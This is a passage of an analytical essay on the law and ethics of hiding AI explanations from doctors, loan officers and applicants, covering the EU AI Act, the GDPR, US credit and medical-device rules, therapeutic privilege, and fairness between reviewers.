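Article 13 concerns what the provider gives the deployer. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A hospital might be able to interpret a simple risk score from a manual showing how many patients with each score later fell ill, without explanations of individual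 cases.

Article 14 concerns the individual user more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. "Enabled" refers to availability, so a doctor who can open an explanation with one click can use it to interpret the recommendation, even if she rarely does.

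The same article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine. A counter-explanation, or a reminder of how often the AI is wrong, would fit this wording better than hiding persuasive explanations, because a doctor who doesn't know that her hospital has hidden explanations is no more aware of the bias than before. A defender of withholding could still argue that hiding them serves the purpose of the requirement. No court has tested either argument.

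Article 14 also protects only people with an oversight role, and the deployer chooses them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these people to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the deployer free to organise its staff. Perhaps a hospital could therefore appoint one senior doctor as overseer and withhold explanations from everyone else. This reading is untested too. The passage on automation bias counts against it by singling out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of the person making the decision.

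Article 26 creates two further problems for a hospital that locks explanations. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions, and those instructions have to describe the oversight measures, including any technical features that help people interpret the output. If the explanation is one of those features, locking it could breach the instructions. And a hospital that locks explanations because some overseers can't judge them is admitting that those overseers may not be competent enough for the role. The law's remedy would be to train them or assign someone else. (The rule that Khanna and colleagues propose avoids this second problem, since it withholds explanations from the more skilled doctors.)

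One training duty already applies. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes how the omnibus weakened this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy. Organisations must take account of each person's knowledge and experience, so they may train a novice differently from an expert. The article neither authorises nor forbids showing novices and experts different screens.

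### What European applicants can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a more established right to information about automated decisions that affect them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

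The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied made her credit standing look very good, even though its assessment had found that she could not afford the contract.

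An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because few people could understand either.

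The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she has actually lived there for five years, she would know to dispute the six-month figure.

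In the court's view, the explanation is meant to let people state their case and contest the decision. It therefore has to be faithful to the AI's actual reasoning. Faithfulness may matter less to decision-makers, as *In Search of Verifiability* argued, but an applicant given a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal will contest the wrong thing. If a language model writes a justification for a score afterwards, that justification might help a loan officer check the score and still fail the court's test, though no court has yet applied the test to such a case.

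Companies can't avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. Countries can restrict the right by law, but only where necessary and proportionate.

### When overreliance creates a right

Article 22 may cover AI decision support even when a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice read the article broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

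Overreliance can affect whether someone is legally owed an explanation. Suppose a loan officer follows 98 of every 100 recommendations to refuse a loan, including most of the wrong ones. An applicant could argue that the software is making the decisions, which entitles her to an explanation of its logic. If that argument succeeded, the bank would also have to show that Article 22 permits the automated decision, for instance because it is necessary for the contract, and offer a human review.

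It is unsettled how far this argument reaches. In the SCHUFA case, one company produced a score and another used it, while here the bank uses its own software's recommendation. There is also no fixed acceptance rate above which a human decision becomes an automated one. Officers might reasonably accept nearly every recommendation if the AI is nearly always right. Still, a bank that hides the AI's reasons from its officers may find it harder to show that they review the recommendations instead of merely approving them.

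Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem by covering decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI's output, whether or not a person was involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

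An opinion article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it. Article 86 could matter more for decision support, though, because the GDPR applies to human decisions only through arguments like the one about the loan officer. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively, which would match the standard in CK's case.

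Patients have less to gain from Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III. The National Law Review puts credit assessment under Annex III but medical devices in the separate product group. If the software that recommends atorvastatin is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the man with high triglycerides can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation. He would have to rely mainly on ordinary medical law, which requires his doctor to tell him about the treatment and its risks, but that isn't the same as telling him why an AI suggested it.

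### Two American rules

In the United States, one federal statute protects the loan applicant and another gives software makers a reason to keep doctors informed.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either give the specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The law therefore lets a lender withhold its reasons until the applicant asks, as long as the applicant knows they are available.

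Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. If a loan officer sees only "refuse, 80%" and follows it, the bank still has to find out which factors lowered the score. It could hide those factors from her, but the software would have to be able to supply them.

Since a 2016 amendment, the American legal definition of a medical device has excluded some software that advises health professionals. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images, such as the X-ray and skin disease systems in the earlier experiments, doesn't qualify, and neither does software that advises patients directly.

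The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now tolerates some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the requirement for independent review comes from the statute, so the agency can't remove it. The guidance recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and how the developer validated it. This description can appear in the software or its labelling, so it doesn't have to accompany every recommendation. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient, such as which data are missing.

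A company that fails the condition can still sell its software, but must treat it as a device, which can mean seeking the agency's permission first. The company therefore has a strong commercial incentive to give the doctor an explanation, but she has no personal right to one that she could enforce in court.

### Three designs under these rules

A bank or hospital could hide explanations by default but leave them one click away, lock them for some staff, or refuse to give the applicant any reasons. The entries below are interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on any of these designs.

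| Rule | Hidden by default, one click away | Locked for some staff | Denied to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26, once they apply | Probably lawful | Doubtful if those staff are overseers | Not covered, though the applicant must learn that AI is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Lawful | Lawful if the bank can still explain the decision | Unlawful wherever the article applies |
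| GDPR | Lawful | Lawful, but may make decisions look automated | Unlawful if the decision counts as automated |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lawful | Lawful if the bank can still give specific reasons | Unlawful after a refusal |
| American exemption for clinical software | Probably kept | At risk | Not relevant |

The button is the safest of the three, but it has to be usable when the doctor needs it. If opening the explanation took five minutes and she had ninety seconds per patient, the hospital could hardly claim she could use it. The American guidance makes a similar point about emergencies, when a professional may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Staff also need to know that the button exists, because a designer who hides it in a settings menu, hoping nobody will look, has in effect locked the explanation.

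The locked design raises the hardest questions. If the software company builds in the lock, its product wouldn't let every intended user review the basis for its advice, so it could lose the American exemption. If the hospital adds the lock afterwards, the company could argue that it hadn't intended the product to be used that way. In Europe, the hospital would need to show that the locked-out doctors could interpret the output another way, or that they weren't overseers.

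Staff also become affected persons when their employer classifies them by how much they over-rely on AI. A loan officer's overreliance score is personal data, so under the GDPR she can already ask her employer for a copy. Annex III of the AI Act includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, which could cover software that uses probe questions to classify staff. If it does, then once Article 26 applies, the bank would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the software. The loan officer might also be able to demand an explanation of her classification under Article 86, especially if it affected her pay or promotion. Losing on-screen explanations probably wouldn't be a significant enough effect by itself.

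The bank can't defend the third design by arguing that explanations mislead some applicants. The limits on disclosure in CK's case protect other people's data and trade secrets, not applicants from misunderstanding. Where readers may struggle, the GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly for children. A bank could also end up with this design by accident. If its officers normally answer applicants' questions but the software doesn't let them see the explanation, someone else at the bank must have it and be responsible for passing it on.

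### When the rule tracks age, disability or language

A rule for withholding explanations can be unlawful even if nobody has a right to an explanation. EU employment law forbids open discrimination and also neutral-looking rules that put workers of a certain age, or with a disability, at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Similar protection covers ethnic origin, which may correlate closely with results on a language test.

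A hypothetical hospital withholds AI explanations from staff who respond slowly to probe questions. The rule affects 24 of its 40 doctors over 55 (60%) and 48 of its 160 younger doctors (30%). Older doctors are twice as likely to lose their explanations, although the software has no data on anyone's age. Slow responses might also be a sign that someone uses a screen reader or is working in a second language.

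Reducing medical errors is clearly a legitimate aim, but the hospital would have more trouble showing that its selection rule is appropriate and necessary. A rule that misclassifies four doctors in ten, like the need-for-cognition questionnaire in the earlier example, is hard to call appropriate. The rule also isn't necessary if a button, a trimmed explanation or a short delay would reduce errors just as well, so the missing experiments on premise 3 are a legal problem too. But a court might decide that losing an explanation isn't a real disadvantage, particularly if the doctors' decisions improved. Neither outcome is certain, because this use of discrimination law is untested.

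Employers usually have a further duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. Withholding a bar chart from a blind loan officer because she "can't use" it would blame her for the software's failure to make the chart accessible.

The hospital can check whether its rule discriminates, but checking for disability bias may require sensitive health data. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain harmful biases. They may use it only if other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The article doesn't require these checks. It is also unclear whether it covers bias in who sees an explanation, as opposed to bias in the AI's recommendations, though according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, harmful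 biases can result from what deployers do.

Article 5(1)(b) applies to more extreme cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exploiting people's vulnerabilities among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban covers vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, so a low need for cognition or a heavy workload wouldn't count by itself. The AI must also distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Hiding explanations from a doctor to prevent mistakes is unlikely to meet that test. A lender that hid unfavourable reasons from elderly customers so that its software could steer them into ruinous loans would come much closer to meeting it.

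## Paternalism, fairness and uneven oversight

Premise 5 is that the resulting differences between users are fair and do not weaken oversight. A hospital could meet every legal duty to explain and still treat users unfairly or weaken oversight, because those duties mostly concern whether an explanation is available, not whether two doctors in the same job both see it.

### The case for withholding

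A defender of withholding can argue that an explanation does not always leave its reader better informed. If a fluent explanation makes a doctor more confident in the wrong drug, she has more information but understands her patient's needs less well. Similarly, in a study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made students solving visual puzzles more confident but no more accurate.

Khanna and colleagues point out that colleagues who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge, which helps listeners decide how much weight to give their reasons. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. In their experiment, explanations made students revise their beliefs more, by 0.084 on the researchers' scale when the advice was wrong but only 0.030 when it was right. (Students may have had less to revise when the advice was right, because they often agreed with it already.)

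Even some advocates of transparency accept part of this argument. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors benefit from seeing how an AI reached its recommendation. But they compare a language model that writes justifications for another system's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does. They suggest that people who can't analyse the rhetorician's arguments carefully may do better to ignore them.

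Showing everyone the same explanation can also have unequal results. MIT IMES quotes Orson Xu, who led the skin disease research, as saying that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. The people who performed worst without the AI deferred to it most. A hospital that shows all its doctors the same explanation treats them equally, but patients whose doctors are easily misled may face more mistakes.

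The problem may not be limited to medicine. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The study suggests that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only give a recommendation.

### Therapeutic privilege

Doctors have long worried that information can harm patients. The Hippocratic writings advise physicians not to reveal a patient's condition, because many patients had got worse after hearing it. The modern version is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information she reasonably believes would seriously harm the patient's health.

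The UK Supreme Court limited this privilege in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which made her baby likely to be larger than average. Women in her position had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor, Dr McLellan, had a policy of not telling such patients about the risk, because most of them would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left him severely injured.

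The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any risk that a reasonable person in their position would probably consider significant. A doctor may still withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor considers unwise.

The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, which guides British doctors, is similarly strict. It says that "serious harm" must mean more than the patient getting upset, refusing treatment or choosing an alternative. *The 'therapeutic privilege exception'* (Carr, 2023) says that doctors rarely use the privilege as a legal defence and that it succeeds even more rarely.

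The trend isn't the same everywhere. Menon, Entwistle and colleagues discuss a ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal that might extend therapeutic privilege to cover patients who don't strictly lack the capacity to decide but might refuse recommended treatment.

Selective transparency looks uncomfortably like Dr McLellan's policy. She withheld information because of what her patients would do with it, and a designer who hides explanations from users likely to over-rely on them does so for the same reason. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) counts help as unjustified paternalism when, among other cases, the helper could have given people the information they needed to choose for themselves. A designer could warn doctors that the AI's explanations sound just as convincing when the AI is wrong, and let the doctors decide whether to read them. If that warning worked, hiding the explanations would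 be hard to justify.

The paper also argues that filtering information to steer someone towards a preferred choice is deception. Kropf (2026), in *Unjust silence*, more cautiously notes that withholding information isn't the same as deceiving. Software that displays "explanation hidden" withholds the explanation without deceiving the user, but it would deceive them if it implied that no explanation exists.

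Kropf's main objection to therapeutic privilege is that it can cause epistemic injustice, or wronging people as knowers, for example by dismissing what they say because of prejudice. A doctor who loses access to AI explanations because of a personality questionnaire might have a similar complaint, especially if the questionnaire often misclassifies people. Her complaint would be weaker if she had repeatedly accepted wrong AI advice, since that is evidence about her work rather than prejudice.

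### Deciding on someone else's behalf

The analogy fails in one important respect, because Mrs Montgomery was entitled to take risks with her own body, even unwisely, but a doctor has no comparable right to take risks with her patients. Withholding an explanation from the doctor to protect her patients is closer to a workplace safety rule than to paternalism in the strict sense, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. If withholding it reliably prevented mistakes, the doctor's wish to see the explanation would not be enough reason to stop.

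A patient may tell her doctor that she doesn't want to hear about the risks of a drug, but the doctor can't decide on her behalf to go without the AI's reasons for recommending it. The General Medical Council requires doctors to explain their reasons when they recommend a treatment, and an AI's suggestion is a poor reason by itself.

The hidden information is different too. Mrs Montgomery's doctor hid a well-established risk, while an AI's explanation may be a plausible story that had little to do with its recommendation. There is less reason to show such a story, but an explanation can also contain relevant facts that a doctor using the AI has overlooked, such as a high triglyceride reading, and locking the explanation would hide those too.

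The Supreme Court also said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they can't reasonably be expected to understand. Defenders of withholding can cite this to argue that more information isn't always better. But the court's solution was to make the information comprehensible, which supports rewriting a confusing explanation rather than hiding it.

The objection to paternalism still applies in full to someone using a symptom checker at home, who is deciding only for themselves.

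### Telling users how the system sorts them

One test of a selective design is whether it would still work if the hospital described it openly to the doctors it sorts. Dr McLellan's policy would have failed this test, because if she had told patients that she was hiding a risk to stop them from asking for caesareans, they would have asked about the risk.

Hiding an explanation doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, because a doctor who knows an explanation is hidden still can't read it. Whether she would accept this depends on the reason. Under the rule Khanna and colleagues propose, the hospital could truthfully say, "You diagnose well unaided, and our AI's explanations might mislead you." A message saying "Our questionnaire suggests that you don't enjoy thinking" would be less welcome, and the doctor could give different answers next time.

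Disclosure could also make a doctor's classification out of date, as could debriefing after a reliance drill. It might lead her to paste the case into a public chatbot and read its explanation instead, which would defeat the purpose of the lock and could expose the patient's data. If the system hides explanations when the AI is unsure, doctors who know this will treat a missing explanation as a warning. That might help them, but an ordinary confidence score could give the same warning without hiding anything.

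The hospital should also be able to describe the design to patients. Some might not mind that their doctor sees less of the AI's reasoning than a colleague does, if she makes fewer mistakes as a result. Without evidence that she does, the hospital would find the design awkward to explain.

### Two reviewers

Suppose Maya and Tom each review 1,000 loan applications with the same AI, which is wrong about 100 applications in each set. Maya catches 50 of the errors and Tom catches 25. An applicant assigned to Maya therefore has a 5% chance of a wrong decision from an uncaught AI error, while one assigned to Tom has a 7.5% chance.

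Both reviewers see explanations at first. The table uses invented catch rates to show what might happen if the bank withheld the explanations from one reviewer.

| Who loses explanations | Errors Maya catches | Errors Tom catches | Errors missed, of 200 | Gap in applicants' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 25 | 125 | 2.5 points |
| Tom, and it helps him | 50 | 40 | 110 | 1 point |
| Tom, and it harms him | 50 | 15 | 135 | 3.5 points |
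| Maya, and it helps her | 60 | 25 | 115 | 3.5 points |
| Maya, and it harms her | 40 | 25 | 135 | 1.5 points |

Different screens can therefore make applicants' risks more equal or less equal. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In the last row, the gap shrinks only because Maya gets worse, which helps none of Tom's applicants. In the row above it, the gap grows although nobody is worse off.

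The table also leaves out the 900 applications per reviewer on which the AI is right. If Tom catches 15 more errors without explanations but also rejects 15 more correct recommendations, a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, he makes as many mistakes as before. If withholding explanations lowered his acceptance of wrong recommendations by 5 points and of correct ones by 11, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, he would catch five more errors but reject 99 more correct recommendations.

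How the bank assigns applicants also matters. If it assigns them at random, everyone starts with the same 6.25% risk, although some then have worse luck. If Tom works in the only branch in a poor district, the extra risk falls on people who may already find it hard to get credit.

The bank could reduce the gap without hiding anything. If Maya and Tom both reviewed all 2,000 applications, and their misses were independent, both would miss 50% × 75% = 37.5% of the AI's errors. That is 75 errors instead of 125, and every applicant would face the same risk. The true number would probably be higher, because an explanation that misleads Tom may well mislead Maya too. Having both review every application would also double the work.

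### When everyone gains but some gain more

Buçinca and colleagues checked their results for a similar problem, intervention-generated inequality, because they regarded people with a high need for cognition as already privileged. In the meal experiment, these people gave correct complete answers 44% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 23% for people with a low need for cognition. Cognitive forcing could widen that gap even if it helped both groups.

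Whether this is unfair depends partly on who is harmed. If Maya becomes better at her job and Tom doesn't, Tom's applicants are no worse off than before. They have a stronger complaint if the bank could have spent the same money helping Tom. Tom may also have a complaint, since a reviewer who catches fewer errors is less likely to be promoted.

Withholding explanations could also make a skill gap permanent. Suppose a hospital hides them from inexperienced doctors because those doctors can't yet judge them. If doctors learn to judge explanations partly by reading them, the hospital will keep finding that the same doctors aren't ready. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that shows the opposite danger, that medical students may also learn from plausible misinformation.

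In an example from Lim and colleagues, an AI recommends a different treatment from the one a doctor had in mind, and its explanation shows that the patient's ethnicity was one reason. She investigates and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. Without the explanation, she might have chosen the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing she could use with later patients.

However, Gajos and Mamykina's participants did not measurably learn from explanations that came with recommendations. Hiding ordinary explanations may therefore harm doctors' skills less than Lim and colleagues' example suggests, though a few hours of nutrition questions can't show what happens over a career.

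### Responsibility without information

According to Lim and colleagues, a doctor who disagrees with a very accurate AI but can't see its reasons has two bad options. She can follow her own judgment, knowing that the AI is more likely to be right, or defer to it without knowing what was wrong with her judgment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes such deference as "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding". It also warns that users may assume the AI has already taken their own reasons into account, when it may have had no access to them.

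If the patient comes to harm, people may blame the doctor anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they had little control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

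The operators had both missing and misleading information. A doctor who sees only "atorvastatin 70%" also lacks information, but a persuasive explanation for the wrong drug could mislead the doctor, as the tank that stayed full misled the operators. So a hospital could create a moral crumple zone by hiding explanations or by showing bad ones. Either way, it should record what was on the doctor's screen and accept its share of the blame when the display contributed to a mistake.

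### Faults that nobody reports

Explanations also help institutions find faults in the AI. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants valued explanations as a way to detect wrong data and expose discrimination. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The participants were thinking mainly of the people affected by decisions, but a reviewer can use explanations to find the same faults, often before anyone is harmed.

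Suppose a hospital's AI sometimes bases a diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Each of 20 doctors sees five such cases a month, and each case has a 10% chance of prompting a report if the doctor can see the explanation. The hospital would expect ten reports a month. If it hid explanations from half the doctors, it would expect five, still enough to start an investigation. But if the fault occurred only with one clinic's scanner, and the hospital had hidden explanations from everyone at that clinic, it would expect no reports.

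The number of faults reported also depends on who loses access to explanations. Khanna and colleagues would hide them from the more skilled doctors, who are probably the best at recognising bad reasoning. Even if hiding explanations improved those doctors' own decisions, it could leave faults they would have reported in place for everyone else.

A hospital could recover some of these reports by showing the doctor the explanation after she has made her decision. The explanation would not have influenced her decision, and she could still report anything odd in it. To prevent harm to the current patient, though, she would need to see it before the hospital acted on her decision.

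### People who would rather not know

Users and the companies that employ them may both prefer not to see the AI's reasons. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

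Participants who earned more if loans were repaid were more likely than others to look at the prediction and to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

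In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a later version of the research, Chan (2026) interprets this as wilful ignorance. People who did learn that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. A lender that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to hide explanations, and could use the risk of misleading its staff as a respectable excuse.

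This is also a problem for how most experiments measure success. If the AI correctly predicts that a borrower is less likely to repay, a loan officer who overrides it because the explanation shows that it penalises women has, by the usual definition, under-relied on it. A trial that counted only correct predictions would record the override as harm caused by the explanation, even though preventing such discrimination may be part of the officer's job.

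Users can undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at stake. In Chan's second experiment, an AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, then found out that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, they would know not to trust the label. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they were guided through the logic.

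These results weaken the case for putting explanations behind a button. A button works for a doctor who wants to check a surprising recommendation, but not for a loan officer with a financial reason not to press it. Someone without that incentive, such as an independent auditor, would need to review the explanations instead. The results also mean that a bank can't justify withholding explanations by saying its staff never complained.

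### Conditions for acceptable selectivity

Under the General Medical Council's rules on delaying information, a doctor who doesn't tell a patient everything straight away should let the patient know that there is more to discuss and arrange to share it as soon as appropriate. The doctor must also record what was left out, why, and when it can be shared. A hospital that hid AI explanations from its doctors could usefully give them the same kind of notice and keep the same kind of record.

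Doctors would also need access to explanations on request, and a way to appeal against their classification without proving that the software was wrong. For example, a doctor could ask for a new test or for a colleague to review her recent decisions. The hospital would have to audit the results by group among both staff and patients, because checking only the staff could miss that the doctors without explanations mostly worked in one district.

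Finally, the hospital would need a trial showing that withholding explanations helps. Khanna and colleagues want regulators to require randomised trials rather than mandate particular kinds of transparency. The trial should include the missing comparison with a button, and it should count how often users reject good advice or fail to notice discrimination, as well as how often they accept the AI's mistakes.

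The trial would also have to be fairly large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement in Tom's catch rate from 25% to 40%, researchers would need about 150 AI errors in each half of the trial. If the AI errs in one of every ten cases, that means 1,500 cases per half. Detecting an improvement from 25% to 30% would take about 12,500 cases per half. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, and real trials need more cases because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

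A defender of withholding explanations could accept all these conditions, but if doctors can see the explanation on request, it is only hidden by default. To justify refusing those requests, the defender would need the trial to show that even doctors who ask for the explanation do better without it.

Some objections would remain even after a successful trial. An appeal helps a doctor the software has misjudged, but even one it judged correctly may resent an employer that decides which arguments she can handle. The trial's results would also apply only to the version of the AI it tested, since an update might change how convincing or accurate the explanations are.

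Patients' objections are the hardest to answer. The doctor gets notice, access and the right to appeal, while the patient bears the risk and usually can't choose who reads the AI's advice. Even if withholding explanations reduces mistakes overall, it may make some doctors worse, and their patients will probably never find out.
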